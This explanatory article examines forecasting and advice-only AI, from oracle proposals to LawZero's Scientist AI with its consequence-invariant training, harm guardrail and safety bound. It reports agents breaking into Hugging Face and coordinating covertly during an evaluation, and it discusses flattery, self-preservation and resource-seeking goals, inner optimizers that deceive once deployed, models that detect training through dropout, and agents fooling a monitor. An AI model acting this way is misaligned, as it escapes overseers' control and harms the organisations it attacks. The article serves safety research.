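# Forecasting and expert-advice AI as a safer route before general machine intelligence

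## What machine forecasters, advisers and general agents are

Forecasting AI estimates how likely future events are. Expert-advice AI tells people what would probably follow from their choices. In their pure form, neither acts on its answers. Since at least 2005, some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have suggested that developers build systems of this kind before general machine intelligence, or instead of it. General machine intelligence (more often called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) means software that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Supporters of the suggestion argue that a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm than one that acts. Critics reply that the line between answering and acting is less clear than it looks, or that few buyers will accept a system that only gives answers when another can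 do the job.

A machine forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities for events whose outcome nobody yet knows. An adviser tells people the likely results of each of their options and leaves them to choose and act. A general agent plans and acts by itself to achieve goals across many kinds of task.

Agency comes in degrees. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say it depends on how strongly a system pursues goals, how intelligent it is, and what range of actions is open to it (its "affordances"). Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot move a muscle to change anything.

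### One question, three systems

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading abroad, and a health minister has to decide whether to close the border. (The figures here are invented.)

A forecaster needs a question that someone can later settle, so the minister's staff ask how likely the country is to record more than 50,000 cases by 30 June. The forecaster gives a probability of 40%. They ask again, this time on the condition that the border closes within a week, and it gives 30%. It outputs only these probabilities, perhaps with some reasons. It does not show whether a difference of ten percentage points would justify stranding citizens and losing trade.

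The second number can also mislead. Governments tend to close borders when an outbreak already looks bad, so the chance of a large outbreak given a closure can differ a good deal from the chance that would result from closing the borders. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, makes this complaint about conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen if something else happens first. It argues that no wording of the bet quite captures the causal claim the reader wanted.

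An adviser starts from the decision. It would compare closing the border, testing at airports and doing nothing, estimate cases, deaths and costs under each, and point out which assumption most affects the comparison. These estimates are still predictions, but about the effects of choices. The minister considers them and decides whether to sign an order.

An agent gets a goal ("keep cases under 50,000 at the lowest cost") and access to the ministry's systems. It drafts the order, writes to the airlines, books quarantine hotels, and tightens or loosens the rules as case counts change. The minister might approve each step or hear about it afterwards. The agent also makes forecasts, but it uses them to choose its next action.

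The same model could underlie a forecaster, an adviser or an agent, and whether a system counts as an adviser depends partly on how people use it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a bad actor could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, acting on the answer, and reporting back what happened. This can also happen through laziness. If a minister's office carries out every recommendation without reading it, the adviser has become an agent that acts through civil servants.

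### How to grade a forecast

Machine forecasters already exist as products. Most consist of a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, inside a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and combines its answers. Astral Codex Ten asked one from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system launched three subagents (further copies of a model, each with a part of the work) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A superforecaster, a person with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters of world events, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question.

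The three forecasters agree, but they could all be wrong, and nobody can check this forecast until 2040. Even then, a single outcome would be weak evidence of their accuracy, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster requires many resolved questions and a rule for scoring the forecasts.

The usual rule for scoring probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on how to measure a forecast's quality. The score now named after him is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement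 Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of a forecaster with no skill.

Squaring looks like a technical detail, but it is what makes honesty pay. Say the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise the penalty is p². The average penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

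The forecaster cannot change the last term, which reflects how uncertain the event itself is. The first term is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, also states that the expected score has a single minimum, at the true probability, where it equals q(1 − q).

If the true chance of an event is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21. A forecast of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 in the 70% of cases where the event happens and 0.81 in the rest, for an average of 0.25. A forecast of 0.5, which favors neither outcome, has the same average penalty as the forecast of 0.9.

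If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this definition and adds that such rules encourage the forecaster "to be honest". Trading profit is not a proper scoring rule. *Foresight Arena* notes that a trader can raise profits by betting heavily on near-certain events, whatever his skill at prediction.

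This honesty is narrow, because a proper score gives a forecaster a reason to report its belief but can't make that belief a good one. The derivation also treats q as fixed, which assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. A published forecast about a border closure may well influence whether the border closes.

A forecaster's score means little by itself because some questions are harder to predict than others. The best (lowest) score a forecaster can expect is 0.25 on coin flips and near zero on sunrises, so scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

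Forecasters can also be judged separately on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of rain on half of its days and a 50% chance on the other half, so that it rains on 30% of days overall. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart is also calibrated, but is more useful and has a better average score of 0.17 (lower is better).

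These distinctions matter for machines because developers can use a scoring rule as the reward in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models were trained on questions from already resolved news events, under five different reward rules. All five rules were strictly proper, so in theory they reward the same honest answer, but a finite amount of training stops short of that ideal, and the resulting forecasters differed. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score and the best separation of events that happened from events that did not, while training on a logarithmic score produced the lowest calibration error.

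### Two things called "forecasting AI"

The FutureSearch system is a general language model used for forecasting. Before it was used this way, an AI company trained the model to continue human text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and very likely to carry out tasks as well.

The phrase can also refer to a goal-free predictor, which nobody has yet built at full scale. Its makers would train it from the start only to estimate what is true or likely, with no reward for the effects of its answers. The leading design is Scientist AI, from the group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They aim to get the first without the second through consequence-invariant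 training, in which no signal depends on what the model's answers bring about in the world. Their definition of honesty requires more than a scoring rule can ensure. An honest predictor must be calibrated and non-strategic, which means it may be mistaken but no preference about the results influences its answers.

Evidence about general models used as forecasters does not automatically apply to predictors trained without those models' earlier training, which leaves habits behind. If a scaffolded chatbot beats human experts at predicting elections, a predictor without that training might not do as well. Similarly, a chatbot caught shading its answers to please a user is weak evidence about a predictor whose training never rewarded pleasing anyone. The safety argument for that predictor does not apply to the chatbot either.

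The experiment with five scoring rules falls between the two. Its questions had already resolved, so the models' answers could not affect the outcomes, and that stage of training looks consequence-invariant. But the models had already been trained as language models, and Bengio and colleagues consider learning to imitate human text a plausible source of hidden goals, so the later stage does not rule out hidden goals acquired earlier.

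### The oracle

The older name for an AI that only answers questions is "oracle". *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala on the forum LessWrong, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first suggesting it. In "Re: Passive AI", a mailing-list message from December 2005, Bostrom (2005) argued that it seems easier to specify the goal of answering a question within limits (five seconds, these circuits, these sources, ten printed pages) than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. People could then ask the AI what would happen if they did various things and how best to build more ambitious AI. He added that he had no settled opinion. The message already contains both parts of the later proposal, which are to build AI that gives advice and to do so as a first step toward more ambitious AI. It also quotes the main objection, from his correspondent Michael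 Wilson, that people who ask an oracle for a plan and carry it out have let the oracle reshape the world through them.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the fullest early treatment of oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box*. They assumed a superintelligent oracle, asked how to control it, and found even this narrow approach full of difficulties. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) list some of the controls researchers had proposed by then: physical containment, yes-or-no answers, a simulated world to run the system in, and a reset after every question so that it cannot gradually manipulate its users. Most of these guard against an oracle that has its own goals and tries to persuade people to serve them. Sarma and Hay also note a more modest use of "oracle", for a module that answers questions in one domain, such as computer algebra.

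Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the sovereign, which pursues long-range aims on its own. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, includes two of his reasons for caution: each type could more or less emulate the others, and whoever can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. It also includes an older objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an oracle needs goals just to decide how to think, since it has to choose what to learn and select from countless possible answers. Writers continued the debate under the name "tool AI".

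The idea returned between 2024 and 2026 for two reasons. Language models became good enough at forecasting for companies to sell it as a service, and the large AI companies turned to building agents, which led some safety researchers to look for an alternative. Their proposals differed from the older idea of an oracle. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They would train the system in containment from the beginning, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

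### Before what?

The phrase "before general machine intelligence" had a plain meaning in 2005, when none was in sight, but it is less clear in late 2026, when general agents are in wide use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, still treats human-level AGI as a target for the coming decade. But it also cites AI runs that translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that there may be no definite "AGI moment", only a steady rise in dangerous abilities.

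"Before" can mean earlier in time, with developers building the forecaster or adviser first and the agent only afterward. They can no longer do this for agents of today's strength, which already exist, but they still can for agents well beyond human ability if they are willing to wait.

"Before" can mean first in strength, where developers build agents and forecasters at the same time but advance forecasting and advice further than the ability to act. This is differential development, the policy of speeding up some AI abilities relative to others because they make the rest safer. Developers can keep building agents under this policy, but they need to be able to advance forecasting separately. It is much less clear that they can when the best machine forecasters run on the same general models as the agents.

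It can also mean first in use, so that governments and companies consult forecasters and advisers on important decisions before they hand those decisions to agents. This sense is the least technically demanding. It may be the hardest to achieve politically, because people have to ask for advice and then take it. A predictor could also serve as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the predicted risk of harm passes a set threshold.

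The positions in the debate match these senses only roughly. Bengio and his colleagues want a predictor without goals, as an alternative to general agents or as a check on them. Others would first develop the forecasting and advice of existing models, so that people are better prepared for whatever comes next. Critics of both positions argue that agents are more useful and that companies and states will build them regardless, so a safer but weaker product changes little. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether anyone can build forecasting skill without also building general ability, how accurate machine forecasters are, whether a predictor's forecasts stay honest when they change the events they describe, and whether people who get better forecasts make better decisions.

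## The case for a predictor trained to have no goals

Scientist AI is the main project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. He and his co-authors sketched the system that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and in July 2026 they published a mathematical argument for its safety. The argument starts from the claim that the way companies train today's AI systems produces what Bengio and his colleagues call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in the system's answers.

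### Where unwanted goals come from

Companies train a leading model in two stages. It first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People write to persuade, to sell and to win arguments, so a model that copies their patterns also copies traces of their goals. The second stage is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that adjusts the network to make rewarded behavior more likely. According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the rewards go to correct answers on problems with checkable solutions, tasks completed in the outside world, and behavior that human raters approve of. After training, the system keeps acting as if rewards were still coming. Bengio adds that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness.

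Raters often score a pleasing answer above a true one, so the model learns to flatter. A more serious form of the same problem is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which help a system achieve almost any other goal. Staying in operation is one, because a system can achieve very little after someone switches it off. Gaining resources or control is another. Nobody needs to program such goals in, and a more capable goal-seeker should be better at finding them.

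In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), dates the attack to July 11–13, and OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude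 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits Bengio's account fairly well, since a system trained on scores would behave as if scores matter, even when learning about them means attacking another company's servers. But one incident can't rule out other explanations, and Bengio himself offers his as a set of hypotheses. The incident is also better evidence for his claims about reward than for his claims about imitation.

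### Intelligence without preferences

If agency depends on intelligence, goals and the means to act, a designer can try to remove one of them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. A highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect the world without the means to act, and one with every means to act but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. LawZero wants to make AI as intelligent as possible while restricting its goals and its means to act.

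The argument that a system can be intelligent and prefer nothing relies on an analogy with physics. Gravity pulls an apple down regardless of who is under the tree, and a perfect simulator of physics would predict where the apple lands without preferring any particular spot. Under this proposal's definition, a system has a goal if it favors one outcome over another when all else is equal. An ordinary classifier that learns to estimate probabilities has no goal in this sense. If its makers give one class double weight, it acquires a preference, because it now favors that class for reasons other than the evidence.

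The analogy to a physics simulator shows at most that prediction without preference is a coherent idea. Unlike a simulator, a useful forecaster would have to learn about the world from the internet. Fornasiere and colleagues say the difficulty arises in the middle of training. A network with random initial settings has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal scientist that LawZero wants to build, but LawZero has to show that the network doesn't pick up goals in between.

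### From text to probabilities

LawZero's design begins with the training data. If the internet filled up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to repeat the claim. LawZero would first rewrite each post as a record that a particular source made this claim at a particular time and place. The record is true even though the claim is false. A predictor trained on such records would learn more about people who say the Earth is flat, without necessarily becoming more likely to repeat the claim.

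LawZero calls this rewriting contextualization. Under Bengio and colleagues' rules, only direct measurements, the outputs of computations that someone has run, and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. Nearly everything else, including the theories in scientific papers, enters as somebody's claim. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become the true statement that a certain person said it.

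The predictor then trains toward a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then raises the probability of hypotheses that made the data likely and lowers that of the rest, which gives the posterior. Here the hypotheses are causal models of the world, treated as computer programs, and the prior can favor shorter ones. Given a question y and a context x, the predictor returns a number Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability P(y | x). The training objective is zero only if Q equals P for every question within the predictor's range. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so a real predictor could only approach it.

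Most of what people want to know never appears in the dataset as a plain fact. The design handles this with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the model has to infer. Whenever the dataset records that someone claimed X, the model must assign a probability to "X is true" as one possible explanation for the claim.

Here is how this could work for a drug company that announces that its new compound lowers blood pressure. (The figures are invented.) The model starts with a 20% chance that the compound works. Companies announce success 90% of the time when a compound works and 50% of the time when it doesn't. After the announcement, the probability is

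(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.31.

Next, a university laboratory reports the same result. Such laboratories report it for 80% of compounds that work and 10% of those that don't, and their errors are independent of the company's. The probability that the compound works rises to about 78%. The model has never seen a record stating as fact that the compound works. When a user asks whether it works, the model infers an answer from what various people said, whereas a model that imitates human text might have produced a press release.

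Bengio and colleagues argue that the model's variable called "the compound works" should end up meaning that the compound works. Their reason is that a single fact can explain many claims by people who have never met and who write in different languages. A model without such facts has to account for each claim separately, so good explanations should contain facts about the world as well as facts about who said what. They call this an assumption, and suggest testing it by checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

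The number of possible latent statements is enormous, so a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a few that seem relevant to a question. The predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over several such sets. For example, a network's estimate of whether a mathematical conjecture is true may be very uncertain at first, but much more confident once the network has a proof sketch whose steps it can assess. The system can also show the sketch to the user.

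Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the part that proposes explanations doesn't have to be neutral if the part that judges them is. This seems a little too quick, because a lawyer who presents only true facts can still mislead an impartial judge by leaving out the rest. The 2026 paper replies that the training objective applies to the final averaged probability, so a misleading selection of considerations counts as an error if it pulls the answer away from the posterior. How well this works depends on how often training catches such selections.

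LawZero would not start from an existing language model, because the safety argument depends on using contextualized training data from the beginning. But Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could fine-tune an existing model toward the same objective and see whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately.

### Training that ignores consequences

Nothing described so far would stop the network from acquiring goals during training. To prevent this, LawZero relies on consequence-invariant training, which forbids rewarding predictors, or choosing between them, based on the real or expected effects of their predictions.

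This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as less obvious ways for those outcomes to influence training. If engineers saved ten versions of a predictor, deployed each for a month and kept the one with the smallest errors, a version whose forecasts nudged people into more predictable behavior would have an advantage, even though nobody meant to reward nudging. LawZero's engineers would have to choose between versions using the fixed dataset alone. They could record what happened after deployment and use those records in a later training run, but not in the current one.

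This rule may be hard to keep over several generations of a product. If a laboratory's forecaster performs badly in use, the laboratory will want to change something, and its next design will then depend on the consequences of the last one.

The predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers. The rule concerns which predictors training favors and does not limit the questions they can answer. Forecasts that change the events they describe create further difficulties.

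Bengio and colleagues make the rule precise using symmetry. Consider every way of relabeling possible futures that leaves the past alone and keeps all prior probabilities the same, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Let σ be one of these relabelings, and let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabeled question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every σ,

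Pr(σQ(t) | σQ(t − 1)) = Pr(Q(t) | Q(t − 1)),

where Q(t) is the predictor after t steps of training. An update toward a predictor that leans to heads must be exactly as likely as the mirror-image update toward one that leans to tails.

In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at each moment. A published forecast influences the direction, and any forecast that gives a step to the right a probability between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor with the hidden goal of bringing the number to +10 would need to forecast above 50% whenever the number was below 10, including at both +5 and −5. But if swapping left and right leaves the predictor unchanged, a forecast above 50% at +5 requires a forecast equally far below 50% at −5. So a predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +10.

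The predictor could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also says that the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which it does not analyze, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the property from a system's behavior. It requires the property only of the training process. A half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly lack the symmetry itself, so something else has to rule out dangerous errors during training.

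### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, ordinary program code uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much.

The code measures the difference in log-odds, which for a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). In an invented example, the risk of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 3 in 1,000 if it answers, so the log-odds rise by about 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the answer. If the risk were 50% either way, the log-odds would not change and the guardrail would allow the answer, because it measures only the risk that the answer adds.

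This rule assumes that silence is the safe option. That is reasonable for a question about explosives, but less so for a doctor's question about a dose in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is also risky need a separate analysis.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01. Each increase falls below a threshold of 0.5, but if the effects add, the log-odds rise by 10 in total, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster becomes about 2%. The safety argument must therefore also assume that even an ideal predictor, with its guardrail in place, would stay within an acceptable total risk over its whole period of use. Establishing this is left to whoever deploys the system.

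A more basic worry is that the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that understates harm can get past it. The central theorem of the 2026 paper is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound

In the theorem, a predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. This lets them ask whether dangerous predictors are rare among predictors that are about equally accurate. Showing that they are rare among random networks would not rule them out, because accurate predictors are also very rare among random networks and training still finds them.

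The theorem uses two quantities. R_shell is the fraction of dangerous predictors in the worst band, for networks with random initial settings. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the starting fraction, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of the bands' fractions after training, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

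Suppose, using invented numbers, that one random predictor in a billion is dangerous, even in the worst band, and that training can make dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common (a C_bad of 1,000). The chance that training yields a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because every probability is at most 1. The bound would also be 1 if C_bad were 1,000 and one random predictor in 1,000 were dangerous. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it can hold even when the bound is uninformative.

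The argument therefore depends on how large the two factors are. The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes coordination. A system trying to escape human control would need to give many misleading answers over a long time, each consistent with the others. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared this to winning at Go by luck. If about one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a game takes about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 1 in 10^200.

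Go also shows why a small R_shell isn't enough. Programs trained by reinforcement learning beat the best human players, so training can evidently find a strategy that random play would essentially never find. It can because the reward points toward winning. The equivalent of C_bad was astronomically large, which canceled out the rarity of such strategies.

Bengio and colleagues accept that rarity alone would not be enough. They claim that consequence-invariant training has no equivalent of the reward for winning. Nothing in the training signal distinguishes predictors that cause harm, so training could make them more common only by accident, if they shared some feature that training does respond to. This claim is plausible and the whole argument depends on it, so a proof would be most useful here, but the theorem takes it as a premise.

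The authors offer a simpler result for readers who doubt this premise. As training approaches the posterior, the predictor's behavior approaches that of the ideal predictor, so if the ideal predictor is safe with its guardrail, the trained one eventually will be too. This result doesn't need C_bad, but it applies in the limit of unlimited computation, which real training runs don't reach.

### How small are the two factors?

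Nobody has measured R_shell. The paper gives the example of an imagined guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, the predictor would need to misjudge about 100 important turns of conversation with each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors make any given error of this kind, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000.

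The figure of 1 in 10^20,000 depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If the predictor had one mistaken belief, such as that agreeing with a distressed person never does harm, that belief could produce all 10,000 errors at once, and the relevant fraction might be nearer to 1%. The paper describes the figure as illustrative and states that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual fraction, however the errors are correlated, so it already accounts for errors with a shared cause. Correlated errors therefore don't undermine the theorem, but they remove the reason for thinking that R_shell is tiny.

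They do have something to say about blind spots. Training must give real weight to questions about harm, so a broad misjudgment would raise the loss and push the predictor into a less accurate band. This doesn't help with the simple bound, which uses the worst band of all. It does help with a refined version in an appendix, where each band counts only in proportion to how likely training is to be in it. In that version, the dangerous fraction within a band is at most

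exp(K + I + log N − dΨ).

K measures how much the features that training responds to happen to reveal about where the dangerous predictors are, and I measures any bias in the initial settings. N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. The term dΨ offsets these three. Here d is roughly the number of questions on which predictors in the band can differ, which is vast, and Ψ measures how unusual a dangerous pattern is relative to d. If dΨ is much larger than the other terms, dangerous predictors are vanishingly rare.

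But Bengio and colleagues note that Ψ collapses if the errors that matter for harm lie in "flat" directions, along which a predictor can change a lot while its loss barely changes. Errors about a rare kind of harm could plausibly lie in such directions, since training seldom covers the relevant questions unless someone has thought to include them.

The paper proposes testing the claim that R_shell is small by training many networks from different random settings and searching each band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim for that kind of harm, but finding none would support it only weakly, because a fraction such as one in a billion is far too small for this kind of search to confirm. Randomly initialized networks also almost never land in the accurate bands, so researchers would need special sampling methods even to look there. The paper mentions some candidates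 from statistical physics.

### Can anyone build the rewriting step?

The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm for it. A program would have to go through something like the whole internet and decide what is a measurement, what is a claim and who made each claim. If it labels a false claim as a fact, the predictor will treat that claim as settled.

LawZero's answer is to be conservative. Its system records anything doubtful as a claim, separate checks look for suspicious "facts", and the predictor should become less certain where its data are poor. When an audience member at Bengio's talk asked about adversaries who plant false text, he gave a similar answer, that a planted text is evidence only that some website carried it on some date. This is an advantage over ordinary training, but it doesn't cover attacks on the rewriting program itself, as Bengio and colleagues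 acknowledge. Many coordinated false claims could also still look like good evidence to a model that has misjudged its sources.

The conservative policy also has a drawback. If almost everything is treated as a claim, the predictor sees few plain facts outside mathematics and measurement, and may not learn what it means to ask for a fact about politics or business. The latent truth variables are supposed to fill this gap. When asked which part of the program was most likely to prove hard, Bengio picked this one. He said he had arguments that the meaning of the latent variables should not drift, but could not completely rule out drift. This is a concern for anyone who wants forecasts of wars and elections, because the data on those subjects would consist mostly of claims.

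### Beliefs that stay hidden

Even a well-trained predictor might leave things it has learned out of its answers. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a model to report what it has learned when people can train it only on questions whose answers they can check. A model trained this way might learn to give the answer that a human checker would believe, even if that answer is false.

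Bengio doesn't claim to have solved this, but he argues that safety needs less than a full solution. The predictor can be treated as answering "true" when its probability is close to 1, "false" when it is close to 0, and "unknown" when it is in between. With enough data and computation, he says, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" when it could have correctly answered "true" or "false", so its confident answers are reliable. That would be enough for a guardrail, which can treat "unknown" as a reason to block.

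Whether an action will cause harm may have no settled answer today, but the data and the prior fix the posterior probability of harm. A statement such as "The posterior probability of harm from this action is between 0.90 and 0.95" therefore has a definite answer. The predictor can give confident answers about such probabilities, and the same reasoning applies to them.

The formal guarantee is weaker than "it does not lie." Bengio and colleagues define a failure as the predictor being much more confident than the posterior warrants, for example above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They show that such failures become rarer with training, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior on the kinds of questions people ask. This result applies to the questions as a whole, so the predictor could still be overconfident on a few unusual ones, and questions about unprecedented harms are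 likely to be unusual. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend wide safety margins.

They also rely on the Explainer to reveal hidden beliefs, since the statements it proposes are in ordinary language and feed into the prediction. This check would miss any belief that the network can't express in words. They reply that such a belief matters for safety only if it leads to a coordinated pattern of wrong answers about harm, in which case the bound applies to it. Their answer to the problem of hidden beliefs therefore depends on the same two unmeasured factors.

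### A goal-seeker inside the predictor

A network trained for one purpose might develop an internal process that pursues another, which safety researchers call an inner optimizer. It could give accurate answers throughout training, because accuracy keeps it from being changed, and then mislead people once it is in use.

Bengio and colleagues reply that an inner optimizer that affects the answers should leave traces in the stated explanations, where auditors can find it. Even if it leaves none, they argue, it still has to produce coordinated errors about harm, and the bound covers those errors whatever their cause. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder.

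The second reply assumes that the errors exist in the function that training measures. The theorem treats a predictor as a fixed rule that gives each question the same probability in training and in use. An experiment by LawZero's own researchers is relevant to this assumption, though it tested existing language models rather than a Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* page summarizes the experiment (copy from November 2026).

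Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed a passage, they disturbed its internal activations at one sentence. They either masked some of the activations, which imitates dropout, a common training technique, or added random noise. Then they asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, the models could also learn to tell masking from noise. Qwen3-32B did this better than chance even without examples, and its accuracy rose with the strength of the disturbance. It did worse when the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, which suggests that it already tended to match each disturbance with its correct label.

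Developers use dropout during training and normally switch it off afterward. The researchers therefore raise the possibility that a model could detect dropout and recognize that it is in training, without any clue in the text. A predictor could then follow one rule in training and another in use, and the loss would measure only the first. The experiment doesn't show that any model uses the signal in this way, but it does show that the description of a predictor as one fixed rule needs checking in a real network. It also suggests an easy precaution, training without dropout.

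The 2026 safety paper contains no experiments. Its press release, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions and says the team is proposing experiments to test them. The release also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is a fair description of the ideal posterior, which is both accurate and indifferent to outcomes, but it is less clearly true of a system that stays silent whenever it is unsure about harm.

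### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor itself might work toward harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse. For example, an honest predictor would answer a poisoner's question honestly unless the guardrail stopped it.

They also exclude honest errors that come from too little data or computing power. This exclusion is broad because the theorem measures danger against the posterior, whose only evidence is the dataset. If a new kind of pathogen has left no trace in the data, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly, call a fatal experiment safe and still not count as dangerous. The argument also doesn't apply if someone has rigged the prior or the dataset, or if several such predictors interact.

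Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could limit misuse by letting users ask only for facts and not letting them ask how agents would behave. The second restriction would stop someone from asking how an expert chemist would make a drug. Read literally, it would also stop the minister in the earlier example from asking whether a neighboring country will close its border. Most questions in political and economic forecasting are about what people will do, so a forecasting service would need a looser rule and would have to rely more on the guardrail to prevent misuse.

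Finally, the argument doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, such as a scaffold that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best serve some goal and then takes that action.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Scientist AI would watch over agents such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. A capable enough agent may look for actions that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. The theorem addresses how rarely training should produce a predictor that is itself dangerous, but it gives no assurance about a predictor that another system is trying to fool. Bengio said in his talk that LawZero would also have to design the agents so that they don't attack the guardrail.

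## The case for developing forecasting and advice ahead of other abilities

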